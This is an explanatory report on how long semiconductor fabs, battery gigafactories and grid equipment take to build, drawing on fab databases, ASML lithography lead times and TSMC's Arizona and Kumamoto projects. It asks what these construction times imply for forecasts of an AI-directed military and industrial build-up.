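# How long it takes to build chip fabs, battery gigafactories and grid equipment, and what that implies for an AI-directed military build-up

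## What a construction time measures and why it matters for forecasts

A construction time runs from the start of building work on a site to a later milestone, such as the first goods produced. Published figures cover semiconductor fabs, which make chips on silicon wafers, and battery gigafactories, which make battery cells and have a yearly output measured in gigawatt-hours. Most of the people who collected these figures wanted to compare countries or argue about subsidies. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) now use them to estimate how soon a state could have new factories producing for its armed forces if AI could do all the planning, engineering and management. This kind of growth, in which humans or robots still do the physical work, is called AI-directed expansion.

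After 1945, American military planners worried about a war with the Soviet Union and wanted to know how fast industry could remobilise, so they took up the economist Wassily Leontief's tables of what each industry buys from every other. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, recounts this in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) and argues that military power still rests on industrial capacity. He writes that a two-year head start means four times the production in an economy that doubles its output every year, but only twice the production if doubling takes two years. A few months' difference in how long a plant takes to build can therefore matter a good deal, and people who quote construction times often count from different dates.

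### From announcement to full output

The first date in a project's life is the announcement, which costs little. Tom's Hardware's *CHIPS Act beneficiaries 'mired in NIMBY fights and two-year permits'* described three subsidised American projects where construction had not started when it was published: a Micron memory fab in New York, an SK hynix plant in Indiana and an Amkor packaging plant in Arizona. Environmental reviews and local protests were delaying them. The next stage is permitting. According to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, a council of advisers to the US president found in 2017 that permits can take 12 to 18 months for larger fab projects.

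Groundbreaking is the start of physical construction. The building is finished some months later but cannot make anything yet. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, gives more weight to the work inside the building: installing and qualifying precision equipment, developing the process and getting workers who can run it. That work begins with tool move-in, the date when crews start to install production machines. Some chip fabs have 2,000 process tools, with an average of 50 process and utility connections each, according to Semiconductor Digest.

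The next stage is first output, a trial batch that shows the production line works. Volume production, or regular output for customers, follows later. The factory reaches nameplate capacity, the output its designers intended, later still, if at all. Actual output can be far below nameplate capacity. Denain and Rivière report that RoboFab, Agility's humanoid robot factory, makes roughly 150 to 500 robots a year against a stated target of 10,000.

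An invented plant shows what the choice of dates does. Suppose that a defence ministry and a manufacturer agree to build a factory for drone batteries, and that the project goes like this:

| Milestone | Date |
|---|---|
| Announcement | January 2027 |
| Permits complete | December 2027 |
| Groundbreaking | January 2028 |
| Finished building | January 2029 |
| Tool move-in | February 2029 |
| First output | January 2030 |
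| Volume production | July 2030 |
| Nameplate capacity | January 2032 |

The battery plant took one year to build from groundbreaking to finished building, which is the figure the construction firm can truthfully report. It took two years from groundbreaking to the first battery and four to nameplate capacity. Counting from the announcement, a military that needed the plant's full output waited five years. Anyone who compared the one-year figure for this plant with the five-year figure for a similar plant abroad would wrongly conclude that one country builds five times as fast as the other.

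Published construction times can differ because they count from different starting points. John VerWey of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington policy institute, averaged 635 new fabs from around the world in *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021) and found 682 days, a little over 22 months, between the start of construction and the start of production. Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, puts an American fab at 38 months, but that includes permits and design. According to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, construction begins in month 14 and lasts 24 months. VerWey's average for the Americas alone is 736 days, also about 24 months, so the two sources nearly agree when both count from groundbreaking. The agreement is loose, because VerWey's figure pools thirty years of projects and his American fabs of the 2010s took longer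 than the earlier ones. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, often cited as an example of a fast build, is likewise described both as a 168-day project and as an eight-month one.

Both fab figures stop at the start of production, so they leave out the ramp-up, the period between first output and planned full output. The invented battery plant takes two years to ramp up, as long as the period from groundbreaking to first output.

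Much of a ramp-up is spent raising yield, the share of units made that are good enough to sell. This is hard in chip making because a wafer passes through thousands of steps, and a change in one can cause defects hundreds of steps later. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a LessWrong post by an engineer at a Samsung fab in the United States, describes how engineers run real wafers, study the failures, adjust the machines and run more wafers. According to the post, a single run can take months, and the whole process has historically taken one to two years at the leading edge. A state that needed chips for guided weapons would have to wait for this process to finish, but most published construction times do not include it.

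### Construction time and lead time

The machines inside a plant have their own lead time, which is the time from order to delivery, including the wait in the maker's queue. A sofa may take three months to arrive even though the workshop needs only three days to make it.

The difference between lead time and fabrication time is large for heavy equipment. The third part of Binder's technical series *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the fabrication of a power transformer, which changes the voltage of electricity on the grid, at about three months, although the lead time is several years. It puts a ship's hull at 12 months, with a backlog of years. Binder therefore excludes queues and counts only fabrication time.

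This is reasonable for a long-run growth rate, since the transformer makers would expand along with everybody else and the queue would shrink. It is much less reasonable for the first years of a military build-up. A government can move its own order to the front, but the factory then delivers later to someone else and makes no more transformers overall. The queue gets shorter only when the maker adds capacity, which also takes time to build.

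Whether a long lead time delays a project depends on the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that sets the earliest date the project can finish. Suppose one machine in the battery plant has a lead time of 18 months. To have it on site in February 2029, the manufacturer must order it in August 2027, four months before the permits are complete. If a cautious board waits until groundbreaking to order, the machine will arrive in July 2029 and every later date will slip by five months. Finishing the building in six months instead of twelve would then gain nothing, because the building would stand empty for longer while it waited for the machine.

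An AI that managed the project well would order early and save the five months. It would shorten the 18 months only if it also ran the machine maker's factory and could find a faster way to work there. Much of the argument about AI and industry is about which delays better planning can remove and which are set by the slowest step.

### The dispute over the records

A forecaster can estimate how long the next plant will take by adding up the time for each step or by looking at how long similar plants took. The set of similar past projects is called a reference class. Using one corrects for optimistic schedules, but the estimate depends on which projects are included.

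VerWey's 635 fabs are a good reference class for new chip plants, with two limits. He included only fabs that had reached production by December 2020. This leaves out abandoned projects and unfinished ones, such as a fab that broke ground in 2018 and needed three years, which makes the average look shorter. He also left out extensions to existing fabs, which leading firms often build and which a state trying to build quickly would probably try first.

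The difficulty is greater for AI-directed expansion, since no state has yet done it. Denain and Rivière look at sudden surges in demand, such as those that drove American tank production in the Second World War and drone production during the war in Ukraine, and say it is unclear whether these cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic as a guide to robot production. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) uses the phrase "reference class tennis" about comparisons with the growth of fruit fly populations. The risk is that each side keeps answering the other's example with one of its own.

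The chief users of construction times are Forethought (the research organisation that published *The Industrial Explosion* by Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), Damon Binder and Epoch AI. People who expect very fast growth start from the best cases. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives about six months as current best practice for a large industrial facility, though it accepts that most factories take one to two years. They argue that if builders can already finish in under a year when they try, an economy with tireless planners and plenty of labour could make that speed normal, and output could double roughly every year. Their opponents start from ordinary construction times. VerWey writes that a fab typically takes two to four years in any country, and the Samsung engineer holds that intelligence can't shorten most of that time, because concrete needs about a month to gain its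 full strength, new equipment has to run for weeks or months before slow-developing faults appear, and wafer processing can't be rushed. On that view, AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise the yearly growth of advanced chip capacity from 14% to perhaps 18%.

The engineer's numbers deserve less weight than the list of obstacles. The engineer calls the central estimate a guess and used an AI model heavily in writing the post. The post also gives the output of ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, as about 65 machines a quarter in one passage and about 65 a year in another. But both sides accept the obstacles. Binder's series keeps minimum times for concrete to set and for fabs to improve their yields, even in the scenario where AI has compressed everything else. The two sides disagree about how much of a normal construction time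 remains once the avoidable part is gone.

Some of the avoidable time has little to do with intelligence. Permits took eleven months of the battery plant's five years, and a government that wanted the batteries badly enough could waive most of them by decree, with or without AI. Binder's fastest scenario removes all regulatory time, so it is partly a forecast about politics. Denain and Rivière, by contrast, assume ordinary human managers and engineers, and estimate that money and urgency alone could get a robot factory built in six to nine months in China, compared with two years or more in most Western countries.

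Even the shorter wait affects a forecast. Denain and Rivière argue that output cannot grow much above its current trend until the new plants open. They imagine a surge in demand for robots at the end of 2027 and ask what the world could be producing three years later. Building capacity takes up much of 2028, which leaves about two of the three years for humanoid robots.

Existing plants can cover part of the gap. Ford converted a car factory in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months, and Ukraine's production of small attack drones began in artisan workshops, without traditional factories, and grew to more than two million a year. Construction times would therefore delay a state least if it were expanding production of drones and most if it were expanding production of advanced chips, which requires a new building, machines with long lead times and a slow increase in yield,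 one after another.

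## Semiconductor fabs: average build times and what fills them

The 635 fabs VerWey studied took an average of 682 days to go from the start of construction to the start of production. Regional averages ranged from 584 to 781 days. His data come from World Fab Forecast, a database sold by SEMI, the chip industry's trade association.

| Region | Mean days, 1990–2020 | In months |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 19 |
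| South Korea | 620 | 20 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 22 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | 23 |
| China | 701 | 23 |
| Americas (mostly the United States) | 736 | 24 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | 26 |
| World | 682 | 22 |

The slowest region took about six and a half months longer than the fastest. It would be a mistake to read the table as a ranking of government policies. VerWey praises Singapore for offering chipmakers plots and ready-made halls that already have power, chilled water and roads, which ought to shorten a build, yet Southeast Asia has the longest average. (The region also includes countries that offer nothing of the kind.)

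The averages by decade differ more. American fabs averaged 665 days in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s, an increase of 38 percent, while the number of new ones fell from 55 to 22. China built 14 fabs in the 1990s, 75 in the 2000s and 95 in the 2010s, and its average fell from 747 days to 675 between the last two decades. Taiwan built a similar number each decade and averaged 610, 703 and then 642 days. This fits the idea that builders get faster with practice, though the American figure for the 2010s is based on only 22 projects, so a single fab that took five years instead of two would add 50 days to it.

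### The gap between Taiwan and the United States

The engineering firm Exyte puts the time to build a fab at 38 months in the United States and 34 months in Europe. Its *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* gives an average of 19 months for Taiwan, half the American figure. Exyte executive Herbert Blaschitz also cited a very large Taiwanese fab that took about 20 months, according to a Semiconductor Digest report from an industry conference. In VerWey's thirty-year averages, American fabs take 82 days, or 13 percent, longer than Taiwanese ones.

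The figures differ partly because only Exyte's include design and permits, and partly because they cover different years. VerWey's American average includes the 55 fabs of the 1990s, when average build times in the two countries differed by only 55 days. In the 2010s the difference was 276 days, or about nine months. Exyte is describing recent projects, so the 2010s are the better comparison, and the gap in that decade is about half of Exyte's.

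The end dates don't match either. Exyte's 38 months run until an American fab can start wafer production, but its 19 months for Taiwan run only until the builder hands the facility over to the owner. If crews install many of the machines after handover, the Taiwanese fab is still months away from making anything. That would explain why Exyte's figure is lower than VerWey's average for Taiwanese fabs of the 2010s, which is 21 months from the start of construction alone. Otherwise, Exyte's clients must build much faster than the Taiwanese average. Some of them may, and Exyte would have had reason to cite them, because Blaschitz was holding up Taiwan as a model and the company sells planning services to Western chipmakers who want to catch up.

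An American fab therefore takes 1.4 to 2 times as long to build as a Taiwanese one. The lower figure, from VerWey's 2010s averages, is more reliable because it measures the same thing in both countries.

Blaschitz attributes the gap to experience. He said Taiwanese construction drawings leave out half the detail a Western crew would need, because Taiwanese crews do this work every day. A state that wants to expand quickly will have crews who can start the next fab without much instruction if it already builds several a year, but it must train them on the job if it has built few.

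### Permits

Permitting comes before construction, so it lengthens the wait for a fab, but VerWey's averages don't include it. State and local agencies issue most US environmental permits, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues less than 5 percent, according to CSIS. The main obstacle is the Clean Air Act, which requires one permit before construction and another for operation. These permits can take 12 to 18 months for a large project, although the EPA has since set a goal of deciding within six months.

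Federal subsidies can also subject a fab to review under the National Environmental Policy Act. CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* describes the law's three levels of review. Ninety percent of proposals belong to classes of project that are exempt from study, but fabs don't qualify. The responsible agency must write an Environmental Assessment and, if it expects significant harm, a full Environmental Impact Statement with public review. VerWey cites a government count of 1,276 such statements from 2010 to 2018, which took 4.5 years on average, more than twice as long as the average fab took to build. The count covers federal projects of every kind, however, so it is weak evidence of how long a fab's review would take. In August 2022 Congress made chip projects eligible for a faster federal track.

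Local government can hold up a project too. When GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, wanted to build in Malta, New York, it had to wait for two town boards to change their zoning. Permits still matter after a fab opens, because engineers keep changing the machines. Intel's flexible air permit for its fab in Aloha, Oregon, approved changes in advance as long as emissions stayed under a limit. VerWey reports that Intel made 150 to 200 changes under it and saved "hundreds of business days".

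VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* blames permitting for part of the American slowness, but his data support this less than the title suggests. He measures build times from the start of construction, so permits issued before then can't explain why American fabs took 253 days longer to build in the 2010s than in the 1990s. Permits needed during construction may have added some time.

Lack of practice is a more likely explanation. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* says that nobody had built fabs on a large scale in the United States for more than 20 years, which left few builders with the skills. VerWey likewise found that between 1990 and 2020 the country built no new fab able to process 100,000 wafers a month. Fab builders also compete with housebuilders and other industries for electricians and other tradespeople. McKinsey adds that electrical, mechanical and plumbing systems have often arrived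 late even when builders ordered them well in advance and suppliers confirmed the dates. Waiving every permit would save perhaps a year at the start of an American project, but the crews and suppliers would be the same.

### From bare ground to the first wafers

A fab can occupy hundreds of acres, and the ground must be free of vibration from earthquakes, motorways and railways. A modern fab uses five million gallons of water a day and as much electricity as 50,000 homes, according to estimates given by VerWey. The power supply must also be steady. When the Texas grid failed in February 2021, Samsung's fab there stopped for weeks and the company lost more than $270 million. Somebody also has to build any missing substation or water main, so a government can save time by preparing sites before any company wants them.

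Construction then has three phases, according to SEMI. Crews put up the core and shell, fit out the building with mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems, and finally install and connect the production tools. *Closing The Loop* (Wachsnicht, 2022), written by the chief operating officer of a construction firm, divides the work slightly differently, into the base build, the "process lateral systems" and the tool installation. Process laterals are the branch pipes and ducts that carry gases, chemicals and water from the main lines to each machine's position. Wachsnicht's firm plans backwards from the tools, since their positions determine where the pipes must go.

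Published figures show how long it takes to get permits, build the fab and ramp up production. They give much less detail on the steps within construction, partly because those steps overlap. The schedule below illustrates how a build could fill the 24 months that Exyte gives for construction in the United States. The first and last rows follow the published figures. The lengths of the five steps between groundbreaking and month 24 are round numbers chosen for the example.

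| Step | Months, counted from groundbreaking | Length in months |
|---|---|---|
| Design and permits | −14 to 0 | 14 |
| Piling and foundations | 0 to 4 | 4 |
| Shell | 3 to 11 | 8 |
| Cleanroom, gas, water and power systems | 7 to 18 | 11 |
| Tool move-in and hook-up | 14 to 22 | 8 |
| Process qualification | 18 to 24 | 6 |
| Yield learning and ramp-up | 24 to 42 | 18 |

The five construction steps would take 37 months if done one after another. Overlapping them saves 13 months. A builder can save more time by overlapping them further, within the limits of what each step physically needs.

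Crews start with piling and foundations because the building must hold its machines almost perfectly still. A large fab takes about 785,000 cubic yards of concrete and 83,000 tons of steel reinforcement, according to Semiconductor Digest. The concrete needs weeks to harden, but a fab is so big that some crews can raise the frame at one end while others pour concrete at the other.

Inside the shell, crews build the cleanroom, a hall with air filtered to keep particles from settling on wafers and ruining chips. In a large fab it covers about 40,000 square metres. Around it, crews build the plants that purify water, store gases, treat waste and supply power, and install some 5,600 miles of cabling. Much of this work can start before the roof is finished, but the building must be sealed before the last stage of the cleanroom.

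Tool move-in starts in the parts of the cleanroom that are ready. One of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines travels in 40 freight containers on three cargo planes and 20 trucks. Connecting the machines to their supplies, called hook-up, is slow because a large fab needs over 50,000 connections, according to Semiconductor Digest. A crew that had eight months for the job would have to finish more than 200 every day.

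Process qualification follows, in which engineers send trial wafers through the whole sequence to check that the machines work together. The industry calls the first such run "first silicon". A wafer has to pass through every kind of machine, so the run can't finish until at least one of each is running. The schedule therefore depends more on when the first machine of each kind arrives than on when the last one does. The fab can add the others during the ramp-up, while engineers raise the yield.

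Labour also limits how fast a fab can be built. Exyte estimates that a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. At 2,000 hours per worker per year, a 24-month build needs an average of 7,500 to 10,000 workers. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* gives figures of 6,000 construction workers and three to five years for a typical fab, which is smaller and has about 1,200 tools. More workers would speed up construction until they got in each other's way, and many have to be skilled pipefitters and electricians.

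Better management can shorten construction slightly. McKinsey describes a fab project where a central system for tracking progress and risks cut eight weeks from the timeline, about 5 percent of Exyte's 38 months. Chip companies report that some of the computation for the masks that carry a chip's pattern now runs 40 to 60 times faster, but *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) notes that the machines that print the pattern and the processing of the wafers have not sped up to match.

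### Lithography machines and other process tools

Equipment accounts for over 80 percent of what a fab costs, by Exyte's estimate, and one kind of machine is harder to get than the rest. Lithography machines use light to print the circuit pattern on the wafer, layer by layer. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML has its monopoly in the machines that use it. The standard model, known as low-NA, costs about $200 million. A newer one, High-NA, prints features about 40 percent smaller and costs about $400 million. (NA stands for numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can use.)

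ASML made 44 low-NA machines in 2025 and put its capacity for 2026 at around 65 (ASML, 2026). The Samsung engineer's post gave 65 as both a quarterly and a yearly figure, and the yearly one is right. ASML plans to add 30 percent in 2027 and is looking into another 30 percent in 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

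ASML plans to increase output by 30 percent a year, which would double it in a little over two and a half years. Its order book is full, and it has every reason to go faster. Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) reported that ASML conceded in October 2026 that even this growth would fall short of what its customers want, and that it may add perhaps a dozen more machines in 2028.

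Buyers wait more than a year from order to delivery of an EUV machine, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. ASML used to take about 22 weeks to build and test each machine in its own cleanrooms, and is trying to cut this to 15 or 16. The rest of the wait is time in the queue and time spent getting parts from suppliers.

New customers now face an even longer wait. In September 2026, Reuters' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA* described the EUV machines as all but sold out through 2027. A chipmaker without a place in the queue that autumn would be unlikely to get a machine before 2028. It could build the shell while it waited, and with luck both would be ready at the same time. If it ordered the machine only after breaking ground, the delivery date would determine when the fab could open.

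ASML is getting most of its extra output from its existing buildings. It is shortening tests, using former research cleanroom space for production, and working with suppliers to remove bottlenecks. A faster machine, due in early 2027, will also process up to 260 wafers an hour, compared with 230 for the current model, and ASML sells upgrades for older machines. According to Tom's Hardware, these upgrades add capacity much faster than new tools or new fabs do.

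New floor space takes longer. ASML, which supplies the scarcest machine, broke ground on a plant in Eindhoven in September 2026 and doesn't expect to open the first phase until 2029. That is more than two years, about as long as its customers need to build a fab.

As with transformers, a state that moved to the front of ASML's queue would get its machines sooner only by delaying other buyers, at least until ASML expanded production. Export restrictions prevent Chinese chipmakers from buying EUV machines at all.

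A state that wanted less advanced chips could avoid EUV and use older deep-ultraviolet machines. ASML makes about 130 a year of its most capable deep-ultraviolet type, immersion machines. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives 131 for 2025, against 48 EUV machines of both kinds. The Japanese firms Nikon and Canon also make deep-ultraviolet machines, as do several Chinese companies that are newer to the field.

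Chipmakers can also convert tools they already have. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026) reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, is converting tools from an older process to its 3-nanometre process to expand output while it waits for new fabs.

### How well the old averages fit a new fab

VerWey's 635 fabs include small and old ones. A leading-edge fab today has more tools, more connections and machines that didn't exist in 1990, so the average build times might be far too low for it. VerWey tried to control for size by looking separately at fabs that can process at least 100,000 wafers a month. He argues that high volume is closely correlated with advanced technology.

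| Region | All new fabs, mean days | Large fabs only, mean days |
|---|---|---|
| China | 701 | 655 |
| South Korea | 620 | 664 |
| Japan | 584 | 666 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | 720 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 731 |

Large fabs took one and a half to two and a half months longer in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and less time in China and Southeast Asia. Weighted by the number of projects, large fabs averaged about 670 days, slightly less than the whole sample, so size alone evidently doesn't add years. But China built 32 of the 56 large fabs, so this average depends mostly on China. VerWey also warns that foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC own most of China's advanced large fabs. The speed of those fabs shows what experienced firms can do with Chinese builders and officials, and a Chinese state programme run by less experienced firms might not match it.

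VerWey used volume as a stand-in for technology because the data for sorting fabs by technology directly are poor. The OECD's *The chip landscape* built a database of 1,433 fabs from the records of two commercial providers, SEMI and TechInsights, and found the information on feature size inconsistent and incomplete. It also found that many capacity figures were the providers' own estimates, and concluded that confidence intervals would make no sense for these because no measurement underlies them.

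Fab records are less complete for China than for other countries because reporting there is slow and opaque, and the OECD thinks they understate Chinese capacity. VerWey relied on SEMI data from a few years earlier, so his Chinese averages probably miss some fabs. We don't know whether the missing fabs were built faster or slower than the rest.

The OECD counts a fab as in production from its first silicon run, when it may be making only trial wafers. VerWey's production date comes from a related SEMI database. If that database uses a similar rule, his 682 days end well before the fab sells chips in any quantity.

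More recent estimates differ. SEMI expected work to begin on 18 new fabs in 2025 and most of them to start operating in 2026 or 2027, according to Semiconductor Digest. That would be close to VerWey's average, but it was a forecast, and the OECD notes that companies often delay, shrink or cancel the fabs they plan. In 2026 C.C. Wei, the head of TSMC, gave a longer estimate when asked about Elon Musk's plan for a giant fab of his own. He said that a new fab takes two to three years to build, with "no shortcuts", and another one to two years to ramp up, SemiWiki reported. Wei had an interest in discouraging a rival, but TSMC also has the most experience with new fabs.

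Wei's two periods add up to three to five years, the same range that Intel gives for completing a fab and that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives for building one. If this range includes the ramp-up, that may explain why both three to five years and VerWey's 22 months are cited as the time it takes to build a fab. For a leading-edge fab, Wei's two to three years is a better estimate of construction time than VerWey's average, because it comes from that kind of plant. A state that needed the fab's full output would also have to allow time for the ramp-up, and for permits if it didn't waive them.

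## TSMC Arizona and other recent fabs

The dates of TSMC's Arizona fabs can be used to check Wei's estimate and to see whether a company builds faster when it repeats a job in the same place. TSMC is building the fabs one after another on a single campus on the northern edge of Phoenix. TSMC (2020) announced the first on 15 May 2020 as a $12 billion plant for 20,000 wafers a month, with construction to start in 2021 and production in 2024. By the end of 2026 TSMC had pledged $265 billion for a campus of 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC Arizona expansion on Friday*.

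### The dates of the five phases

TSMC calls each fab a phase. In December 2026 the first phase was making chips, the second was receiving its machines, and three more were at earlier stages.

| Fab | Announced | Construction start | Tool move-in | Volume production | Original target | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (4 nm) | May 2020 | April 2021 | December 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | 2024 | 0 to 11 months |
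| Second (3 nm) | December 2022 | By December 2022 | July to October 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 (plan) | 2026 | 7 to 20 months |
| Third (2 nm) | April 2024 | April 2025 | September 2027 (plan) | 2028 to 2030 (plan) | 2030 | None so far |
| Fourth | March 2025 | Site preparation by July 2026 | No date | No date | No date | |
| Fifth | March 2025 | 4 December 2026 | No date | No date | No date | |

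The original targets named only a year, so the delays are given as ranges. TSMC's first Arizona fab reached volume production within the year the company had named in 2020, although people often cite it as late. TSMC had postponed production to 2025 but then started before that date.

The second fab slipped further. In July 2023, when the first fab's delay became public, IET's *TSMC delays opening of Arizona chip plant* gave the second fab's opening date as 2026. By March 2025 the date was 2028, according to Elektroniktidningen's Swedish report *TSMC bygger ytterligare fem fabriker i USA*, which gave 2030 for the third fab. TSMC has since brought the second fab forward to 2027.

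Reports differ by a few months on when machines reached the second fab. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025) cited a plan for July to September 2026, while Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, gave the fourth quarter. udn's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期* reported that Wei told investors on 15 October that machines were moving in. Focus Taiwan reported in January 2026 that the third fab would get its equipment that year, but it probably confused the third fab with the second. In the transcript of his remarks, Wei gives that date for the second fab, and Chen gives September 2027 for the third.

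The elapsed time depends on the starting date, as it did for the invented battery plant.

| Months | First fab | Second fab (plan) | Third fab (plan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement to volume production | 53 to 55 | 55 to 57 | No firm date |
| Construction start to volume production | 42 to 44 | at least 55 to 57 | No firm date |
| Construction start to tool move-in | 20 | at least 43 to 46 | 29 |
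| Tool move-in to volume production | 22 to 24 | 9 to 14 | No firm date |

The second fab's timeline is the same whether measured from the announcement or from the start of construction, because TSMC was already building the fab when it announced it. Both fabs took much longer than VerWey's average of 22 months from construction start to production, though that average covers many simpler plants.

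### Why the first fab took three and a half years

The building went up quickly. According to AnandTech's *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers*, TSMC finished it by the middle of 2022, a little behind schedule, and started moving machines in that December. Installing and connecting the machines and getting the process to work then took 22 to 24 months. This was more than half of the construction time, so most of the delay must have arisen at this stage.

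At the time, TSMC blamed a shortage of skilled labour. On the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), Mark Liu, then chairman, told investors that the company had started with an "aggressive schedule" and now had too few workers who knew how to install equipment in a plant of this kind. TSMC was sending experienced technicians from Taiwan, hundreds of them according to AnandTech, to train local workers.

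Arizona's building unions disputed this, arguing that TSMC was using the shortage as an excuse to bring in cheaper foreign workers. The two sides reached an agreement at the end of 2023. Work slowed at the stage that needs the rarest skills, which fits Liu's account, but a dispute with the pipefitters would have slowed the same stage.

Permits probably delayed the project less than the labour shortage did. Wei said in early 2025 that TSMC had needed a permit for every step and that the work had taken at least twice as long as in Taiwan. The company had also paid $35 million to help draw up some 18,000 rules. The permits and rules may well have held up the crews, but TSMC started construction in 2021, as planned, 11 months after the announcement, and finished the building only slightly late.

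High costs don't seem to have delayed the first fab either. Liu said overseas fabs cost more at first because they are smaller, everything in the supply chain is more expensive, and few suppliers have set up nearby. But he was explaining TSMC's profit margins, and TSMC could pay. The US government finalised its grant of up to $6.6 billion only in November 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*. The first fab was starting volume production at about that time, so TSMC had built it without waiting for the money.

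It is harder to say how much of the delay came from contractors who were new to the work, because the American firms lacked recent practice as much as their employees did. A contractor with no experienced pipefitters can't plan the pipework well, and experienced pipefitters lose time when a contractor brings them parts in the wrong order. Liu's remedy of flying in people who had done the job before would have helped with both problems.

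An AI running the project might have noticed the shortage of qualified installers in 2021 and started training more people sooner, but it would still have needed experienced people to teach them. A state that already runs several fabs could lend its own technicians to new sites, as TSMC did, until it was building in more places than they could cover.

### Whether the later phases are faster

TSMC reportedly aims to build its later American fabs in about two years. If that means the time until tool move-in, when the machines start to arrive, the first fab already met the aim at 20 months and the third will miss it by five months. No fab on the campus has come close to two years from construction start to volume production, and none of the published plans would achieve that.

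The second fab took more than twice as long as the first to reach tool move-in, but this doesn't necessarily mean TSMC has got slower, because the company didn't need the fab in a hurry. In January 2024 Liu told investors that the shell was under construction but that TSMC had not decided which technology to put in it, and that the decision depended partly on how much the US government would contribute. TechPowerUp's *TSMC Delays Launch of Arizona Phase 2 Facility* described this as a delay of another year or two. Focus Taiwan reported that after AI companies' orders surged, TSMC brought volume production forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers had urged it to hurry.

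TSMC finished the shell in 2025 and brought in the machines in the second half of 2026. Before any production tools come in, crews install lifts and air handling, then check that temperature, pressure and humidity stay stable, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet*. Even with this work left to do, the empty building gave TSMC a head start when demand rose. A government that expected to need chips could also put up shells before it knew what to make in them, although it would pay for buildings that it might never use.

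The stage after tool move-in is a better test of whether TSMC has learned from the first fab, because the company now wants the output as soon as possible. That stage took 22 to 24 months at the first fab, and TSMC has allowed 9 to 14 months at the second, which uses a more advanced process. The plan is demanding but credible, since Nikkei, as cited by TrendForce, reported that qualifying the lines and ramping up can take up to a year once the tools are in place. If TSMC meets this plan, it will have cut the slowest stage roughly in half.

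In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company was much more confident than a year before, citing the extensive experience it had gained in Arizona. The first fab's yields are now comparable with those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. The city has an interest in saying so, but TSMC would be unlikely to build nine more fabs there if the first worked badly.

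The third fab should show whether this carries over. Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025) reported the groundbreaking in spring 2025. If the machines arrive in September 2027 and TSMC then needs 9 to 14 months, as planned for the second fab, volume production would start between June and November 2028. That is 38 to 43 months after construction began, about as long as the first fab took. If TSMC instead needs as long after the machines arrive as it did at the first fab, production would start in summer 2029.

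Taiwanese law may also limit how soon the third fab can open. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab* reported that Taiwan's parliament had passed a law barring TSMC from taking its most advanced process abroad. The third fab will run 2-nanometre processes, which TSMC can use in Arizona only after it starts producing the next generation, A14, in Taiwan, as it plans to do in 2028. Finishing the fab in 2027 would therefore not have let it open much sooner, so TSMC had little reason to pay to build faster.

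TSMC is increasing the number of fabs it builds at once. It started the second fab about 20 months after the first, and the third 28 months after that. In the next 20 months it prepared the ground for a fourth and broke ground on a fifth. AP's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* described more than two dozen cranes on the site. Output from the campus can grow quickly this way even if each fab takes as long to build as the last, provided there are enough crews and machines for all of them.

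After fabrication, chips need another plant to package them so they can connect to a circuit board, and the most advanced AI chips need a difficult kind of packaging. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company was still applying for permits to start building its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona, more than a year after its first fab there had reached volume production. A state that built fabs to become independent of foreign suppliers would need to build packaging plants at the same time.

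### The same company in Japan

TSMC started building a fab in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, in April 2022, a year after it started in Arizona. Both fabs reached volume production in late 2024, so Kumamoto took about 30 to 32 months and Arizona 42 to 44. In July 2023, on the call in which he postponed Arizona, Liu said that Kumamoto was on track for late 2024.

The comparison is useful because both plants have the same owner, but they make different kinds of chips. Kumamoto uses 12 to 28 nanometre processes, which don't need EUV machines and which TSMC had run for years. Japan also had many more people who had worked in fabs or built them, and it has the shortest average build time of any region in VerWey's data. Two fabs aren't enough to tell how much of the 12-month difference came from the simpler process and how much from the experienced workforce.

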